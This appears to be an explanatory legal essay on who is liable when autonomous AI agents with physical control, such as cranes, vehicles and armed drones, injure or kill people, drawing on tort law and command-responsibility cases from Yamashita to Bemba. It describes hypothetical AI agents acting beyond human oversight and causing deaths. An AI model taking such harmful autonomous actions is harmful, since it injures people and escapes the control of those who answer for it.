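# Legal responsibility for giving AI agents dangerous physical control

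## Who can be held responsible when a machine acts on its own

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system injures someone while acting unsupervised, a court has to decide which person or organisation is legally responsible. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) uses "AI agent" broadly, for systems that people deploy with little or no human oversight and whose behaviour neither developer nor deployer has fully fixed in advance. This section concerns agents with dangerous physical control, meaning authority to operate vehicles, weapons, machines or industrial processes that can kill or injure.

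Two kinds of legal rule could apply when a machine causes harm by acting on its own. One makes a person in charge liable for harm they knew about, or should have known about, and failed to prevent. The other makes whoever runs an unusually dangerous activity pay for the harm it causes, however careful they were. The choice between them decides who pays after an accident, and may also affect how much autonomy an organisation gives a machine.

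### What AI now steers

*Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) lists driving cars, delivering parcels, patrolling for security and caring for elderly people among the jobs that AI-controlled robots already do. Armed forces have deployed AI-controlled drones intended to kill, though in 2025 fully autonomous military robots were not yet common in combat. Some newer robots run on vision-language-action models, which take in images and written instructions and predict the next movement much as a chatbot predicts the next word. *Embodied AI* also cites several reports that industrial injuries rose after AI-controlled robots arrived.

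Driving has the clearest vocabulary for who is in control. It comes from a recommended practice of the engineering body SAE International, which sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. SAE International's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), a one-page chart of the scheme, draws the main line between Levels 2 and 3:

- **Level 2 (supervised).** The car steers and controls its speed at the same time, but the human is still driving, even with feet off the pedals, and has to supervise throughout.
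- **Level 3 (conditional).** The car drives itself in some conditions, such as a traffic jam, and the person in the driver's seat is not driving while the feature is on. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explains the catch: if the system malfunctions or leaves the conditions it was built for, it has to hand control back to a driver.
- **Level 4 (driverless within limits).** The car never requires a human to take over, but it works only in certain places or conditions. A local driverless taxi is the standard example, and it may have no steering wheel or pedals.

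A Level 5 vehicle would drive itself everywhere and in all conditions. By mid-2025 Waymo was carrying passengers at Level 4 in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, according to *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. The levels describe how engineers have divided the driving task, but they do not determine who is liable after a crash.

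### A port crane and the people around it

An invented case helps distinguish the legal terms. A port in England puts an AI agent in charge of a container crane. The agent chooses which container to lift, plans the path and moves the crane. A technician in a control room watches several cranes on screens and can press a stop button. One night the agent lowers a container onto a dock worker and kills them.

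Real ports are partway to using cranes that act on their own. Hamburg's Altenwerder terminal plans to have 14 new cranes by 2030, and MGN's *Hamburg Container Terminal Expands Automated Crane Fleet to Boost Handling Capacity* (2026) calls them both "remote-controlled" and "fully automated". These terms mean very different things to a lawyer, since only the first implies a person at the controls.

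In the invented case, the port is the deployer because it put the agent to work and decided how much it could do unsupervised. The company that built the agent is the developer. The technician is the backup operator, whose job is to step in when the machine fails. The dock worker is the victim. One company can be both deployer and developer, and "developer" often covers several firms. The Law Commission describes supply chains in which one company gathers the data, another trains a general model, a third adapts it to the task and a fourth writes the software around it. It is currently unclear which of these companies owes a duty to the person at the end of the chain.

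The worker's death can lead to both criminal and civil proceedings. In a criminal case, the state seeks punishment and has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In a civil case, the worker's family sues for compensation and typically has to prove its claim only on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not to be true. The family can easily win a civil case on the same facts that fail to secure a conviction.

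### Grounds of liability, from most fault to least

Intention is the simplest ground for holding a person responsible. A manager who intentionally uses an AI-controlled crane to kill a worker has committed murder, with the AI as the weapon.

A manager acts with knowledge if an engineer has told them that the agent cannot detect people in heavy rain and they run it in heavy rain anyway. Recklessness is close to knowledge and means being aware of a risk and unreasonably taking it. Intention, knowledge and recklessness are all forms of the mental element of a crime, or *mens rea*, and most serious offences require one of them. Knowing in a general way that AI systems make mistakes may well not be enough. The Law Commission gives the example of a company whose AI system sends false statements to investors without any employee reading them. Prosecutors would struggle to show that the company knew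 a statement was false, or that it saw the risk and unreasonably took it.

Suppose nobody warned the manager, but the crane's log shows four near misses in the past week and no one at the port opened it. A rule of constructive knowledge treats people as knowing what they should have known, so it treats the manager as having read the log. Superior responsibility, which holds commanders responsible for their subordinates' crimes, relies on this idea.

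In civil law, a defendant is liable for negligence if they failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk and that failure caused the harm. A few crimes, such as causing death by careless driving, also require only carelessness. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) divides the deployer's possible negligence under US law into negligent selection and negligent supervision. The port might have been negligent in selection if it bought an agent without checking its record around people on foot, or in supervision if it gave one technician more cranes than anyone can watch.

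A port facing such a claim will probably argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did, but negligence law requires only that the kind of harm be foreseeable, not the exact mechanism. The Law Commission considers this defence using the example of a household robot that passes an enormous number of tests, then injures an infant while cleaning, for reasons no one can discover. It might be foreseeable that a robot sharing a floor with an infant would somehow hurt the infant. But if the makers took every reasonable precaution, they breached no duty, and the family gets nothing from them in negligence.

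The port might also argue that the agent's own decision broke the chain of causation between the port's conduct and the death. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, addressed this argument in a non-binding statement on English law in July 2026. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) reports that the statement compares an autonomous AI with a child. Courts do not usually treat a child's act, even a deliberate one, as breaking the chain. Missing records may also count against the defendant, because a court may interpret the claimant's evidence generously if a developer failed to log certain inputs it should have logged.

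An organisation commits a failure-to-prevent offence when someone associated with it commits a crime and it had no reasonable procedures to stop them. The organisation can be guilty even if none of its directors knew anything about the crime, but someone else must have committed one. The port could therefore be guilty if the technician committed a crime covered by an offence of this type, but not if the agent alone moved the crane, because then no person would have committed the underlying crime.

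Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer was not at fault. If the technician carelessly ignored an alarm, the port is liable. The taskforce concluded that the rule cannot apply to the AI's own conduct, because it makes one person liable for another person's wrong and an AI is not a person in law. American writers are less settled on this. Gabison and Xian suggest that negligence with possible vicarious liability may suit AI agents better as they come to resemble service providers more than goods.

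English law has a partial substitute in the non-delegable duty, which stays with its holder no matter who or what does the work. Employers owe their staff a non-delegable duty to provide a safe system of work. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the taskforce thinks an employer with this duty is likely to be liable for harm done by an AI even if using the AI was not negligent. So the dock worker's family has a good claim if the port employed the worker. The family of a visiting lorry driver killed by the same crane would need another ground for their claim.

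Under product liability, the family's claim is against the maker rather than the deployer. The family has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the death, but in principle not that anyone was careless. This is difficult to apply to the crane because software is partly like goods and partly like a service, and negligence rules normally apply to services. It is also hard to say what counts as a defect in a system that learned its behaviour from data, which is why Herbosch proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect.

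Strict liability in its fullest form requires neither fault nor a defect. Courts have imposed it on abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, which remain dangerous even when done carefully. If running an unsupervised crane counted as such an activity, the port would be liable for a death its crane caused, whatever the evidence about testing, logs and staffing.

Pinsent Masons reported in *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* that, in the taskforce's view, a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. A port that gives a system more control may therefore be able to shift some of the blame to the developer, unless a rule makes the port itself liable.

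### Why a machine is not an employee

When a human drives the crane from its cab, far more legal options are available. The state can prosecute the driver, the family can sue the driver, and the port is vicariously liable for the driver's carelessness. The driver could lose their job, savings and liberty, so they have a reason to take care even when no manager is watching.

None of this applies to an AI agent. Nobody can sue or prosecute it because it has no legal personality, the status that lets a human being or a company hold rights and duties. The law also does not recognise it as having a state of mind. In the investor example, the Law Commission asks what the people at the company knew, not what the AI "knew". A company's guilt usually depends on people too, because courts generally need a human being's act and state of mind to attribute to the company. When the only "decision" took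 place inside the machine, there may be no human act or state of mind to attribute.

Sparrow (2007) argues in *Killer Robots* that docking a robot's wages, locking it up or destroying it would count as punishment only if the robot could suffer in a way that moves us as human suffering does. No existing weapon system is close to being able to suffer in that way.

The legal idea of agency does not fit well either, because it requires one person to agree to act on another's behalf and under the other's control, and an AI system cannot give real consent. Kolt (2025) also warns in *Governing AI Agents* that the incentives, monitoring and enforcement employers usually rely on to keep agents in line might all fail with systems that make decisions people cannot interpret, at a speed and scale people cannot follow.

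One response would be to give AI systems legal personality. The Law Commission raised this as a "potentially radical option" without recommending it. Legal Futures, reporting on the paper, noted that this would also require a way to impose sanctions on the system. A court can take a company's assets, but an AI system would own nothing unless somebody funded it, and the main question would then be how much money they had to put in.

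### The responsibility gap

If the machine cannot be held responsible for the death and no human meets the conditions for liability, the result is what the philosopher Andreas Matthias named a responsibility gap. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual tells the operator what the device will do and so passes control from maker to operator. The operator is then responsible for the result if the machine behaves as specified, and the maker is responsible if it does not. This division fails when a machine keeps learning in use. Matthias imagines a robot pet that teaches itself to gallop because galloping saves battery power, and then runs into a small child. The maker did not program the gallop, and the parents did not ask for it. Matthias concludes that society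 must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

Sparrow applies the argument to war, using the example of an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned the buyers that the system could choose wrongly, and in any case they could not predict its choices. The commanding officer ordered the mission but did not select the target. The machine cannot be punished. Sparrow compares the case to that of child soldiers, who have enough autonomy to escape their commanders' control but too little to be blamed themselves. He concludes that using such weapons is unethical because it is unfair either to the victims, if nobody is held responsible for their deaths, or to the officer, if they are blamed for something they could not control.

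Other philosophers think the responsibility gap can be closed. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough standing could write a "blank check" by accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can solve the problem. Both replies base responsibility on decisions people make before the machine acts.

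Responsibility depends heavily on what a person must be able to foresee. Matthias considers the objection that a learning machine is statistically predictable, so that a maker might know that 97% of its lifts will go almost perfectly. He replies that this does not help assign responsibility, because it cannot rule out the particular error. He may be right about blame, but his standard is too demanding for compensation. Negligence law has never required a defendant to predict the particular error, and strict liability does not depend on prediction. For example, a port that knows its cranes will hit somebody about once in ten years knows enough to slow them down, fence the yard or buy insurance.

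So the gap is widest in criminal law. The crane worker's family will probably get compensation from someone, at least if the port was the worker's employer. A conviction is much less likely unless prosecutors can find a person who knew of the danger, or whose carelessness was itself a crime. The Law Commission points out that such gaps are not unique to AI, since plenty of harm already happens for which nobody is liable. The Commission focuses on whether a particular gap is unsatisfactory given the reasons for imposing liability, and the answer may differ for punishment and compensation.

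## How courts judged commanders for what they should have known

Since 1945, military and international courts have tried people in much the same position as the port manager who never opened the crane's log. Under superior responsibility, prosecutors first have to prove that a subordinate committed a crime. They then have to prove three elements about the superior:

1. The superior had effective control over the subordinate, meaning the material ability to prevent or punish the crime.
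2. The superior knew of the crime, or the law treats them as having known.
3. The superior failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crime or punish whoever committed it.

Courts agree on this outline but have disagreed about how much a superior must know and how much they must then do. All the defendants in these cases commanded human beings, and whether a machine can be a subordinate is a separate problem.

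### A general who had lost touch with his army

General Tomoyuki Yamashita took command of Japan's Fourteenth Army Group in the Philippines on 9 October 1944, eleven days before American troops invaded the island of Leyte. By the time he surrendered in September 1945, Japanese forces had massacred civilians, starved prisoners and devastated large areas of Manila. American prosecutors listed 123 sets of crimes, the first of which covered the killing and brutal mistreatment of more than 25,000 men, women and children in Batangas province.

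The charge alleged that Yamashita had "unlawfully disregarded and failed to discharge his duty as commander" to control his troops, and had thereby permitted their atrocities. It did not accuse him of committing or ordering them. At trial the prosecutors argued that crimes this widespread and organised must have been notorious, and that if Yamashita did not know of them, he was at fault for not finding out. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita* (1948), they also asked the court to apply to an army the ordinary domestic law principle that anyone who controls a "dangerous instrumentality" and fails to take proper care is responsible for the consequences. Lawyers more often use that phrase about vehicles and machinery.

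Yamashita's defence was that he did not know and could not have known. He testified that American attacks had gradually cut his communications until he was "completely out of touch with the situation". According to his lawyers' account in *Trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita*, he commanded only 120,000 of the roughly 300,000 troops on Luzon, the main island, at the start. His lawyers blamed the Manila massacres on naval troops whom he had commanded since January 1945, for tactical purposes only. He was 150 miles away and could not replace their officers. Soldiers who killed civilians against his orders were also unlikely to tell him.

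The prosecutors answered most of Yamashita's defense. Reports of guerrilla activity in Batangas had still reached him, and some of the atrocities happened near his headquarters. He had issued a broad order to subdue armed guerrillas and had apparently never checked how his troops carried it out. The prosecutors also said that if he could not control his army, he should have told his superiors so that they could relieve him. By that argument, a commander who has lost control of his troops is not excused if he carries on as if he still had it.

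A commission of five American officers found Yamashita guilty on 7 December 1945 and sentenced him to hang. The commission held that a commander may be criminally liable when murder and rape are widespread and he makes no effective attempt "to discover and control the criminal acts". It made no express finding that Yamashita knew about the crimes.

Yamashita's lawyers took the case to the U.S. Supreme Court, which refused in February 1946 to intervene. The majority considered only whether the commission had lawful authority and whether the charge described a violation of the law of war, and did not weigh the evidence. Chief Justice Stone reasoned that the law of war protects civilians and prisoners through the commanders who control the troops, and that this protection would largely fail if the commander of an invading army could go unpunished for neglecting it. Commanders therefore had to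 take whatever measures were within their power and appropriate in the circumstances. The majority never stated whether a commander had to know of the crimes.

Justices Murphy and Rutledge dissented. Murphy objected that American forces had done everything possible to destroy Yamashita's communications and had then condemned him for failing to control his men. He called the charge "the crime of inefficiency in controlling your troops". He accepted that the problem would have been entirely different if there had been some element of knowledge or direct connection with the atrocities. Rutledge focused on the missing finding, because he could not tell whether the commission had convicted Yamashita for knowingly letting the crimes continue or for negligently failing to discover them. Defence counsel said, and the government did not dispute, that the only proof of Yamashita's knowledge was in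 written statements that nobody could cross-examine.

Five of Yamashita's lawyers asked for clemency, arguing that at worst the commission had found "unintentional ordinary negligence". The military authorities refused, and the United States executed him on 23 February 1946.

The Yamashita case left later courts with two possible rules. On a harsh reading, commanders have a duty to find out what their troops are doing, and a court can hang them for neglecting it. On a milder reading, atrocities on such a scale, over nearly eleven months, were themselves a warning, which Yamashita must have received and ignored. The milder reading makes the commission's judgment easier to defend than its own findings do, because the commission never said it had found that Yamashita knew of the atrocities.

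### Information the superior already had

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which the United Nations created to try crimes from the Balkan wars, had to choose between these readings in a case about the Čelebići prison camp in Bosnia. Guards there killed and tortured detainees in 1992. The tribunal's statute made a superior liable if he "knew or had reason to know" of a subordinate's crime.

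The prosecutors argued that a superior had reason to know of his subordinates' crimes if he had information suggesting them, or if he lacked that information because he had seriously neglected his duty to obtain it. In 2001 the ICTY's appeals judges accepted only the first ground. They reasoned that the tribunal's statute punished superiors for failing to act despite knowledge, and did not make failing to acquire knowledge a separate offence.

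The judges also re-examined the trials that followed the Second World War. Some of those courts had spoken of a "duty to know", but the judges found that the defendants in those cases had also received some warning. Field Marshal Wilhelm List had received reports of the crimes. The industrialist Roechling had inspected his works and could not have missed the prisoners' uniforms. In Yamashita's case, the judges adopted the milder reading, that the scale and duration of the atrocities should have put him on notice.

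Their other main authority was Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 86(2) makes superiors responsible for failing to take all feasible measures against a breach if they knew of it or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that it was happening or about to happen. Article 87 requires states to impose duties on their commanders, including a duty to start disciplinary or criminal proceedings against offenders, which applies only where the commander "is aware" of the breach. The conference that adopted the protocol considered a broader "should have known" test and rejected it.

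However, general information counts as a warning if it would put a superior on notice of possible crimes, even if it doesn't describe a particular crime. The judges gave the example of a commander who learns that some of his soldiers have a violent or unstable character, or were drinking before a mission. The information can be oral, and the superior need not have read or absorbed it, as long as it was available to him.

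The port manager's unread log of four near misses would probably meet that test, since a manager cannot escape responsibility by leaving a damning report unread. The crane death is not a war crime, so only the courts' approach to knowledge applies, but it applies quite well.

Later rulings applied the same standard. The IRMCT's *Had reason to know standard* describes a case in which trial judges treated criminal negligence as a third basis of liability, alongside actual knowledge and reason to know. The appeals judges responded by restating Čelebići. (The IRMCT took over the work of the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals.) In the trial of the Rwandan officer Bizimungu, the judges looked for information "sufficiently alarming" to warn him of the risk of similar crimes and justify further inquiry, according to an extract from the Case Matrix Network, which compiles international criminal case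 law.

Čelebići also settled what makes someone a superior. Prosecutors wanted to convict Zejnil Delalić, who had issued orders about the running of the camp, because he had substantial influence over the people who ran it. The judges required effective control, meaning the power to prevent or punish crimes. This control can be informal and indirect, without a rank or letter of appointment. The camp's commander, Zdravko Mucić, was liable because he ran the camp in practice, regardless of how he got the job. Influence without effective control was not enough, and the ICTY's *Appeal Judgement in the Čelebići Case* (2001) upheld Delalić's acquittal.

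### The reward for not finding out

The main criticism of the Čelebići test is that, although it is meant to protect civilians, it rewards commanders who avoid learning about their troops' crimes. If two officers command equally violent troops, the one who sets up a reporting system and receives alarming reports becomes liable if she does too little about them. The other, who sets up no such system and hears nothing, is in a better legal position.

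The appeals judges replied that courts may presume knowledge if a superior had the means to obtain it "but deliberately refrained from doing so". They added that a commander who fails to set up a monitoring system may still face military discipline, even if the failure is not a crime.

Both replies are limited. It is hard to prove that an officer deliberately avoided knowledge when the evidence is a lack of paperwork, and one who was merely lazy or overworked has not deliberately avoided anything. Discipline depends on the commander's own army, which may prefer not to look either. The low threshold is a better answer, because few officers can live among soldiers for months without hearing that some are drunk or violent, so total ignorance is rare. Ignorance would be more likely with a machine that works alone at night, because if nobody records what it does, there may be no rumours to hear.

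The judges accepted this drawback because they thought that convicting every superior who failed to stay constantly informed would come close to criminal liability on a strict or negligence basis. A negligence standard that seems ordinary in a claim for compensation is much harder to justify when the offences are murder and torture and the penalties run to many years in prison.

### Article 28 and its two knowledge tests

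The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that founded the International Criminal Court (ICC), has separate rules for military and civilian superiors. Article 28(a) makes military commanders, and anyone "effectively acting as a military commander", liable if they knew of the crimes or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known". Article 28(b) makes all other superiors liable only if they knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them. The crimes must also concern activities within these superiors' effective responsibility and control.

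Lawyers dispute how much "should have known" requires of a commander. In 2009, pre-trial judges at the ICC interpreted it as an active duty to seek information, whether or not any had reached the commander. That would reject the central holding of Čelebići. But the Čelebići judges wrote that if general information obliges a commander to inquire further, there is no material difference between the test in Additional Protocol I and "should have known" as some post-war courts had used it.

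The table compares the tests by applying them to a superior who ignores a report and to one who never arranges to receive any. It assumes the other elements are present, and its answers are predictions because courts have decided few cases with facts this simple.

| Rule | What the superior must have known | A clear warning arrives and the superior never reads it | The superior sets up no reporting and hears nothing |
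|---|---|---|---|
| Čelebići and Additional Protocol I | Knew, or had information calling for further inquiry | Probably enough | Not enough, unless the ignorance was deliberate |
| Article 28(a), military commanders | Knew, or should have known | Probably enough | Possibly enough |
| Article 28(b), civilian superiors | Knew, or consciously disregarded clear information | Probably not enough, unless they guessed what it said | Probably not enough |

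A company executive would face the civilian test in Article 28(b), which is the hardest of the three for prosecutors to meet. It is close to recklessness, since the executive must have been aware of the information and chosen to ignore it. The head of a private military company who directs armed men in the field might count as effectively acting as a military commander, and would face the "should have known" test instead.

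Earlier law did not clearly favour executives in this way. Mummenthey, an SS officer who managed businesses that used concentration camp prisoners, claimed that he did not know about the prisoners' conditions. The American tribunal replied that "it was his duty to know", although it also found that he did know. The Čelebići judges did not decide whether customary law, the unwritten law that binds all states, applies the same elements to civilian and military superiors.

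Few executives will ever face Article 28. The ICC tries individuals, not companies, and only for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. An executive whose warehouse robot crushes a worker would not be tried there, but could be liable under domestic law on company officers.

### What a remote commander has to do

The ICC's leading case on Article 28 dealt mainly with what a commander must do, and much less with what he must know. Jean-Pierre Bemba led the Movement for the Liberation of Congo (MLC), a political party with its own army. In October 2002 he sent troops into the Central African Republic to help its president, Ange-Félix Patassé, suppress a rebellion. They stayed until March 2003, and some of them murdered, raped and pillaged civilians.

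The trial judges had little doubt that Bemba had effective control over his troops. He had ultimate decision-making authority over the force and controlled the MLC's funding. He could open inquiries and set up courts-martial, he had primary disciplinary authority over the troops abroad, and they withdrew when he ordered them to. The judges also found that he actually knew of the crimes, so they did not need to rely on the "should have known" standard. In 2016 they convicted him unanimously and sentenced him to 18 years in prison (International Justice Monitor, 2018).

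Bemba had created commissions of inquiry, addressed his troops, held a court-martial and written to the UN's representative in the country. The trial judges thought these measures inadequate and found that he had taken them mainly to protect the MLC's image.

In June 2018 the appeals chamber acquitted Bemba by three votes to two. The ICC announced that the majority had found two important errors. The trial judges had convicted him of some acts outside the charges, and they had misjudged whether he took all necessary and reasonable measures. The ICC's *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo* (2018) lists seven mistakes in how they assessed those measures. One was treating his wish to protect the MLC's image as a sign that his measures were not genuine, which in the majority's view affected the trial judges' whole assessment. Another was paying too little attention to the difficulties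 of a "remote commander" with troops in a foreign country. His investigators had depended partly on local authorities for access and contact with civilians, and the trial judges had ignored his claim that he wrote to the country's prime minister asking for an international inquiry.

The majority's reasoning narrowed the duty in several ways:

- **Commanders may weigh costs.** They do not have to use every conceivable measure. They may consider the effect on military operations and choose the least disruptive measure that can reasonably be expected to work.
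- **Judges must name the missing step.** A list of things the commander could in theory have done is not enough. The court has to identify a concrete measure that a reasonably diligent commander would have taken in the circumstances, and prosecutors must give the accused notice of it. The trial judges had faulted Bemba for not moving his troops away from civilians, a measure missing from the charges.
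- **Mixed motives do not spoil a measure.** A commander must act in good faith, but an inquiry that also protects the army's reputation can still be a reasonable response.
- **The scale of the crimes matters.** Measures too weak to stop 500 crimes might have been adequate against the 20 that prosecutors proved.

Some of this is plainly right. Hindsight makes accidents look preventable, and a defendant facing 18 years in prison should know what he is accused of failing to do. The treatment of inquiries is more worrying. A commander is answerable for a badly conducted inquiry only if the court establishes that the flaws were serious, that he knew about them, and that he had the practical ability and authority to correct them. Requiring awareness repeats the problem with Čelebići at a later stage, because a commander who sets up an inquiry and never asks how it is going may be safer than one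 who follows it closely.

Distance raises a similar difficulty, because the majority held that nobody can blame a commander for failing to do what he had no power to do. That is fair to a general whose communications the enemy has destroyed, but the limits on Bemba's power came partly from his own choice to send troops abroad. Before the hearing, the appeals judges had asked the parties whether a commander must withdraw troops once he learns that they are committing crimes. The majority acquitted Bemba without giving a general answer. That outcome is hard to reconcile with the prosecutors' position in 1945 that a general who cannot control his army should say so and step aside.

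Judges Monageng and Hofmański dissented and would have upheld Bemba's conviction (ICC, 2018). They disagreed with the majority about both the scope of the charges and the measures Bemba took. One of the three judges in the majority, Judge Eboe-Osuji, agreed only with the "essence" of its reasons. A vote this divided is a weak basis for a general rule, but the case shows that someone can have extensive control over a force, know about its crimes, and still go free because the court did not properly establish what more he should have done.

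### Whose crime is it?

The trial judges convicted Bemba of murder, rape and pillaging, though he had not personally committed any of them. Lawyers disagree about whether such a conviction punishes the superior for the subordinate's crime or for a separate neglect of duty.

The wording of Article 28 favours the first view, since it makes commanders "criminally responsible for crimes" by the forces they control. The Čelebići trial judges called the doctrine "a species of vicarious responsibility". On appeal, the ICTY judges avoided that label because it might suggest strict liability. They said a commander is on trial for failing to act over his subordinates' offences.

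There are good arguments for treating a commander's failure to prevent or punish crimes as a separate offence. Murder normally requires intention or something close to it, and a commander who merely should have known has neither. The duty to punish is even harder to reconcile with the opposing view, because a commander who first hears of a massacre the next morning and then does nothing cannot have helped to cause it. The charge against Yamashita was also framed as a breach of duty, although his sentence was one a court might have given him for ordering the killings.

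The choice affects what prosecutors have to prove. If the superior is answering for the subordinate's crime, it seems natural to require that the superior's failure contributed to it, and Article 28 does refer to crimes that occur "as a result of" a failure to exercise proper control. Bemba argued that prosecutors had to prove this link, and the prosecutors disagreed. The appeals judges asked both sides how strong any link would need to be. Prosecutors might have to show that the crime would not have happened without the failure, or only that the crime was reasonably foreseeable. The majority then decided the case on other grounds.

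Under Germany's 2002 code of international crimes, a superior who knowingly lets a subordinate commit a crime faces the same penalties as the subordinate, while neglecting supervision is a separate, lesser offence. This is a sensible compromise because it matches the punishment to what the superior did wrong, and courts can punish careless superiors without convicting them of murder.

Even the lesser offence requires a crime by a subordinate. The Čelebići trial judges wrote that "the law does not know of a universal superior without a corresponding subordinate". A commander who ignores every report and skips every inspection does not bear superior responsibility unless someone under their control commits a crime.

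## Can a commander answer for an autonomous weapon

A colonel wants to destroy weapons an enemy has hidden in a city. On her orders, a sergeant launches an armed drone that searches one district for two hours, selects its own targets and attacks them without human approval. The drone's software classifies one building as a weapons store because of its size, its heat and the traffic around it. The building is a shelter for displaced families, and the attack kills thirty people. Neither the colonel nor the sergeant meant to kill civilians or knew the shelter was there.

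*Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) describes a similar mistake, but in its example humans order the strike on a machine's advice. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) classifies weapons by the human's role in an attack. A weapon with a human "in the loop" attacks only on a human command. A weapon with a human "on the loop" attacks by itself, but someone can override it. The colonel's drone is the third type, with a human "out of the loop". Human Rights Watch, which wants such weapons banned, wrote in 2015 that they did not exist yet. Scharf and Bazzy cite reports that a Turkish Kargu-2 drone operated autonomously in Libya in 2020.

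No court has decided a case like the colonel's. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, a 2025 article by Marta Bo, says that nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system. Lawyers can only predict how the elements of superior responsibility would apply, and they already disagree about the first, which requires a subordinate under the colonel's effective control.

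### Is the drone a subordinate?

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) makes the fullest argument that an autonomous weapon is a subordinate of its commander. The paper is about weapons that attack computer networks, but its reasoning also fits a drone. A soldier is a subordinate because he works inside a system of command. His superiors train him, give him orders, watch what he does and correct him, and he makes his own choices within the limits they set. An autonomous weapon works inside the same system. Its commander sets its targets, area and time limit, and can monitor or withdraw it. She does this through software instead of people and institutions, but Buchan and Tsagourias think the relationship "resembles and replicates" the one between commander and soldier.

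They do not claim that commanders have effective control of every autonomous weapon. A commander has control if she can watch the weapon in real time, change its instructions and abort the attack. Her control is doubtful if the weapon acts too fast, sends back more data than anyone can read, or goes somewhere no signal can reach. Their example is Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant. The plant's network was not connected to the internet, so the people who released the worm could not communicate with it afterwards. They accept that a commander has no superior responsibility for what a weapon does if it pursues a goal entirely outside her framework.

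Awkwardly, the colonel would therefore be easier to convict if her drone had a video link and an abort button than if she had chosen a model without them. Buchan and Tsagourias say that a reasonable commander would not deploy a weapon she cannot control. But that concerns what the colonel should have known, which a court does not consider if it finds that she lacked effective control.

Scharf and Bazzy go further and want courts to treat AI systems as "digital subordinates". Commanders would have to train these systems, by designing and testing them properly, and supervise them. Discipline would fall on the humans responsible for the system. Scharf and Bazzy would also count developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders, each in charge of a different layer. Counting all of them is hard to reconcile with the Čelebići ruling that influence without effective control is not enough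 for command responsibility. Buchan and Tsagourias would treat a programmer outside the chain of command as a commander only in exceptional circumstances, and would never treat a manufacturer as one.

In *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, Spadaro (2023) rejects the analogy between autonomous weapons and subordinates. A commander can withdraw, replace or restrict any weapon, including a missile, but that does not make it a subordinate. The trial judges in Bemba's case listed the power to promote and discipline among the signs of effective control, and that power makes sense only over people. Military training assumes that soldiers have common sense and "a basic morality", and it is backed by the threat of punishment. None of this applies to a drone. Spadaro mentions a study in which staff at the Dutch defence ministry attributed more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a drone with a human operator,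 but how people see a weapon does not change its legal status.

Spadaro also argues that commanders must be able to punish subordinates for their crimes, and that nobody can punish a machine. This objection is weaker than the others because Article 28 of the Rome Statute uses the word "repress", which the Bemba trial judges defined to include restraining and holding back. The colonel could restrain the drone by grounding it or having someone reprogram it.

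The wording of the law favours Spadaro's view, though. Article 28 makes commanders liable for crimes by "forces" under their control, which a leading commentary takes to mean organised armed forces, groups and units. The Rome Statute also forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy. Lawyers could dispute whether that rule covers Article 28, because the article sets out who is liable for a crime rather than defining one. But convicting the colonel because a drone resembles a soldier would be much like the reasoning the rule is meant to prevent.

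Scharf and Bazzy say that judges could adopt their approach without a new treaty. But their approach would probably need new law, through an amendment to the Rome Statute, a separate treaty, or a change in what states do and accept as binding. Spadaro considers these options and doubts that any is necessary or useful.

### An act without a crime

Even if a court accepted the drone as a subordinate, prosecutors would have to show that it committed a crime. Under the Rome Statute, the war crime of attacking civilians requires an intentional attack on them, and Spadaro and Human Rights Watch agree that a machine cannot have the necessary mental element.

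Buchan and Tsagourias offer two replies. The first is that a weapon can have knowledge in the statute's sense, which is awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will follow. A drone's sensors register circumstances, and its code links an attack to the destruction of the target. But even if that counts as awareness, it does not help in the shelter case, because the software classified the building as a weapons store. If the drone "knew" anything, it "knew" that it was attacking a lawful target. A human who honestly made that mistake would not have intended to attack civilians.

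Their second reply, which they prefer, is that the wrongful act alone should be enough. They point out that a court can convict a commander without identifying the soldiers who committed the crime, and that the duty to prevent a crime begins before the crime is complete. Their best example is a soldier who kills civilians while too mentally ill to be guilty, because the commander who let it happen can still be liable. On this reasoning, a commander could also be liable for the wrongful act of a machine, which cannot be guilty either.

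Spadaro answers that excuses such as mental illness are exceptional, whereas a machine can never form the mental element. A mentally ill soldier is still a person with legal duties. The US military's law of war manual says that the rules on attacks impose obligations on persons and that objects cannot have obligations. If a wrongful act were enough for superior responsibility, commanders would also be liable for failing to prevent their soldiers' honest mistakes, and the doctrine has never extended that far.

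The sergeant could instead be treated as the subordinate. He is a human under the colonel's command, so superior responsibility applies to him in the ordinary way. But he launched the drone to destroy weapons and had no reason to expect it to hit a shelter, so he committed no war crime. Spadaro points out that if a weapon's autonomy prevents the operator from having the required mental element, the operator's superior is not liable either. Under present law, the colonel is therefore very unlikely to bear superior responsibility for this first strike.

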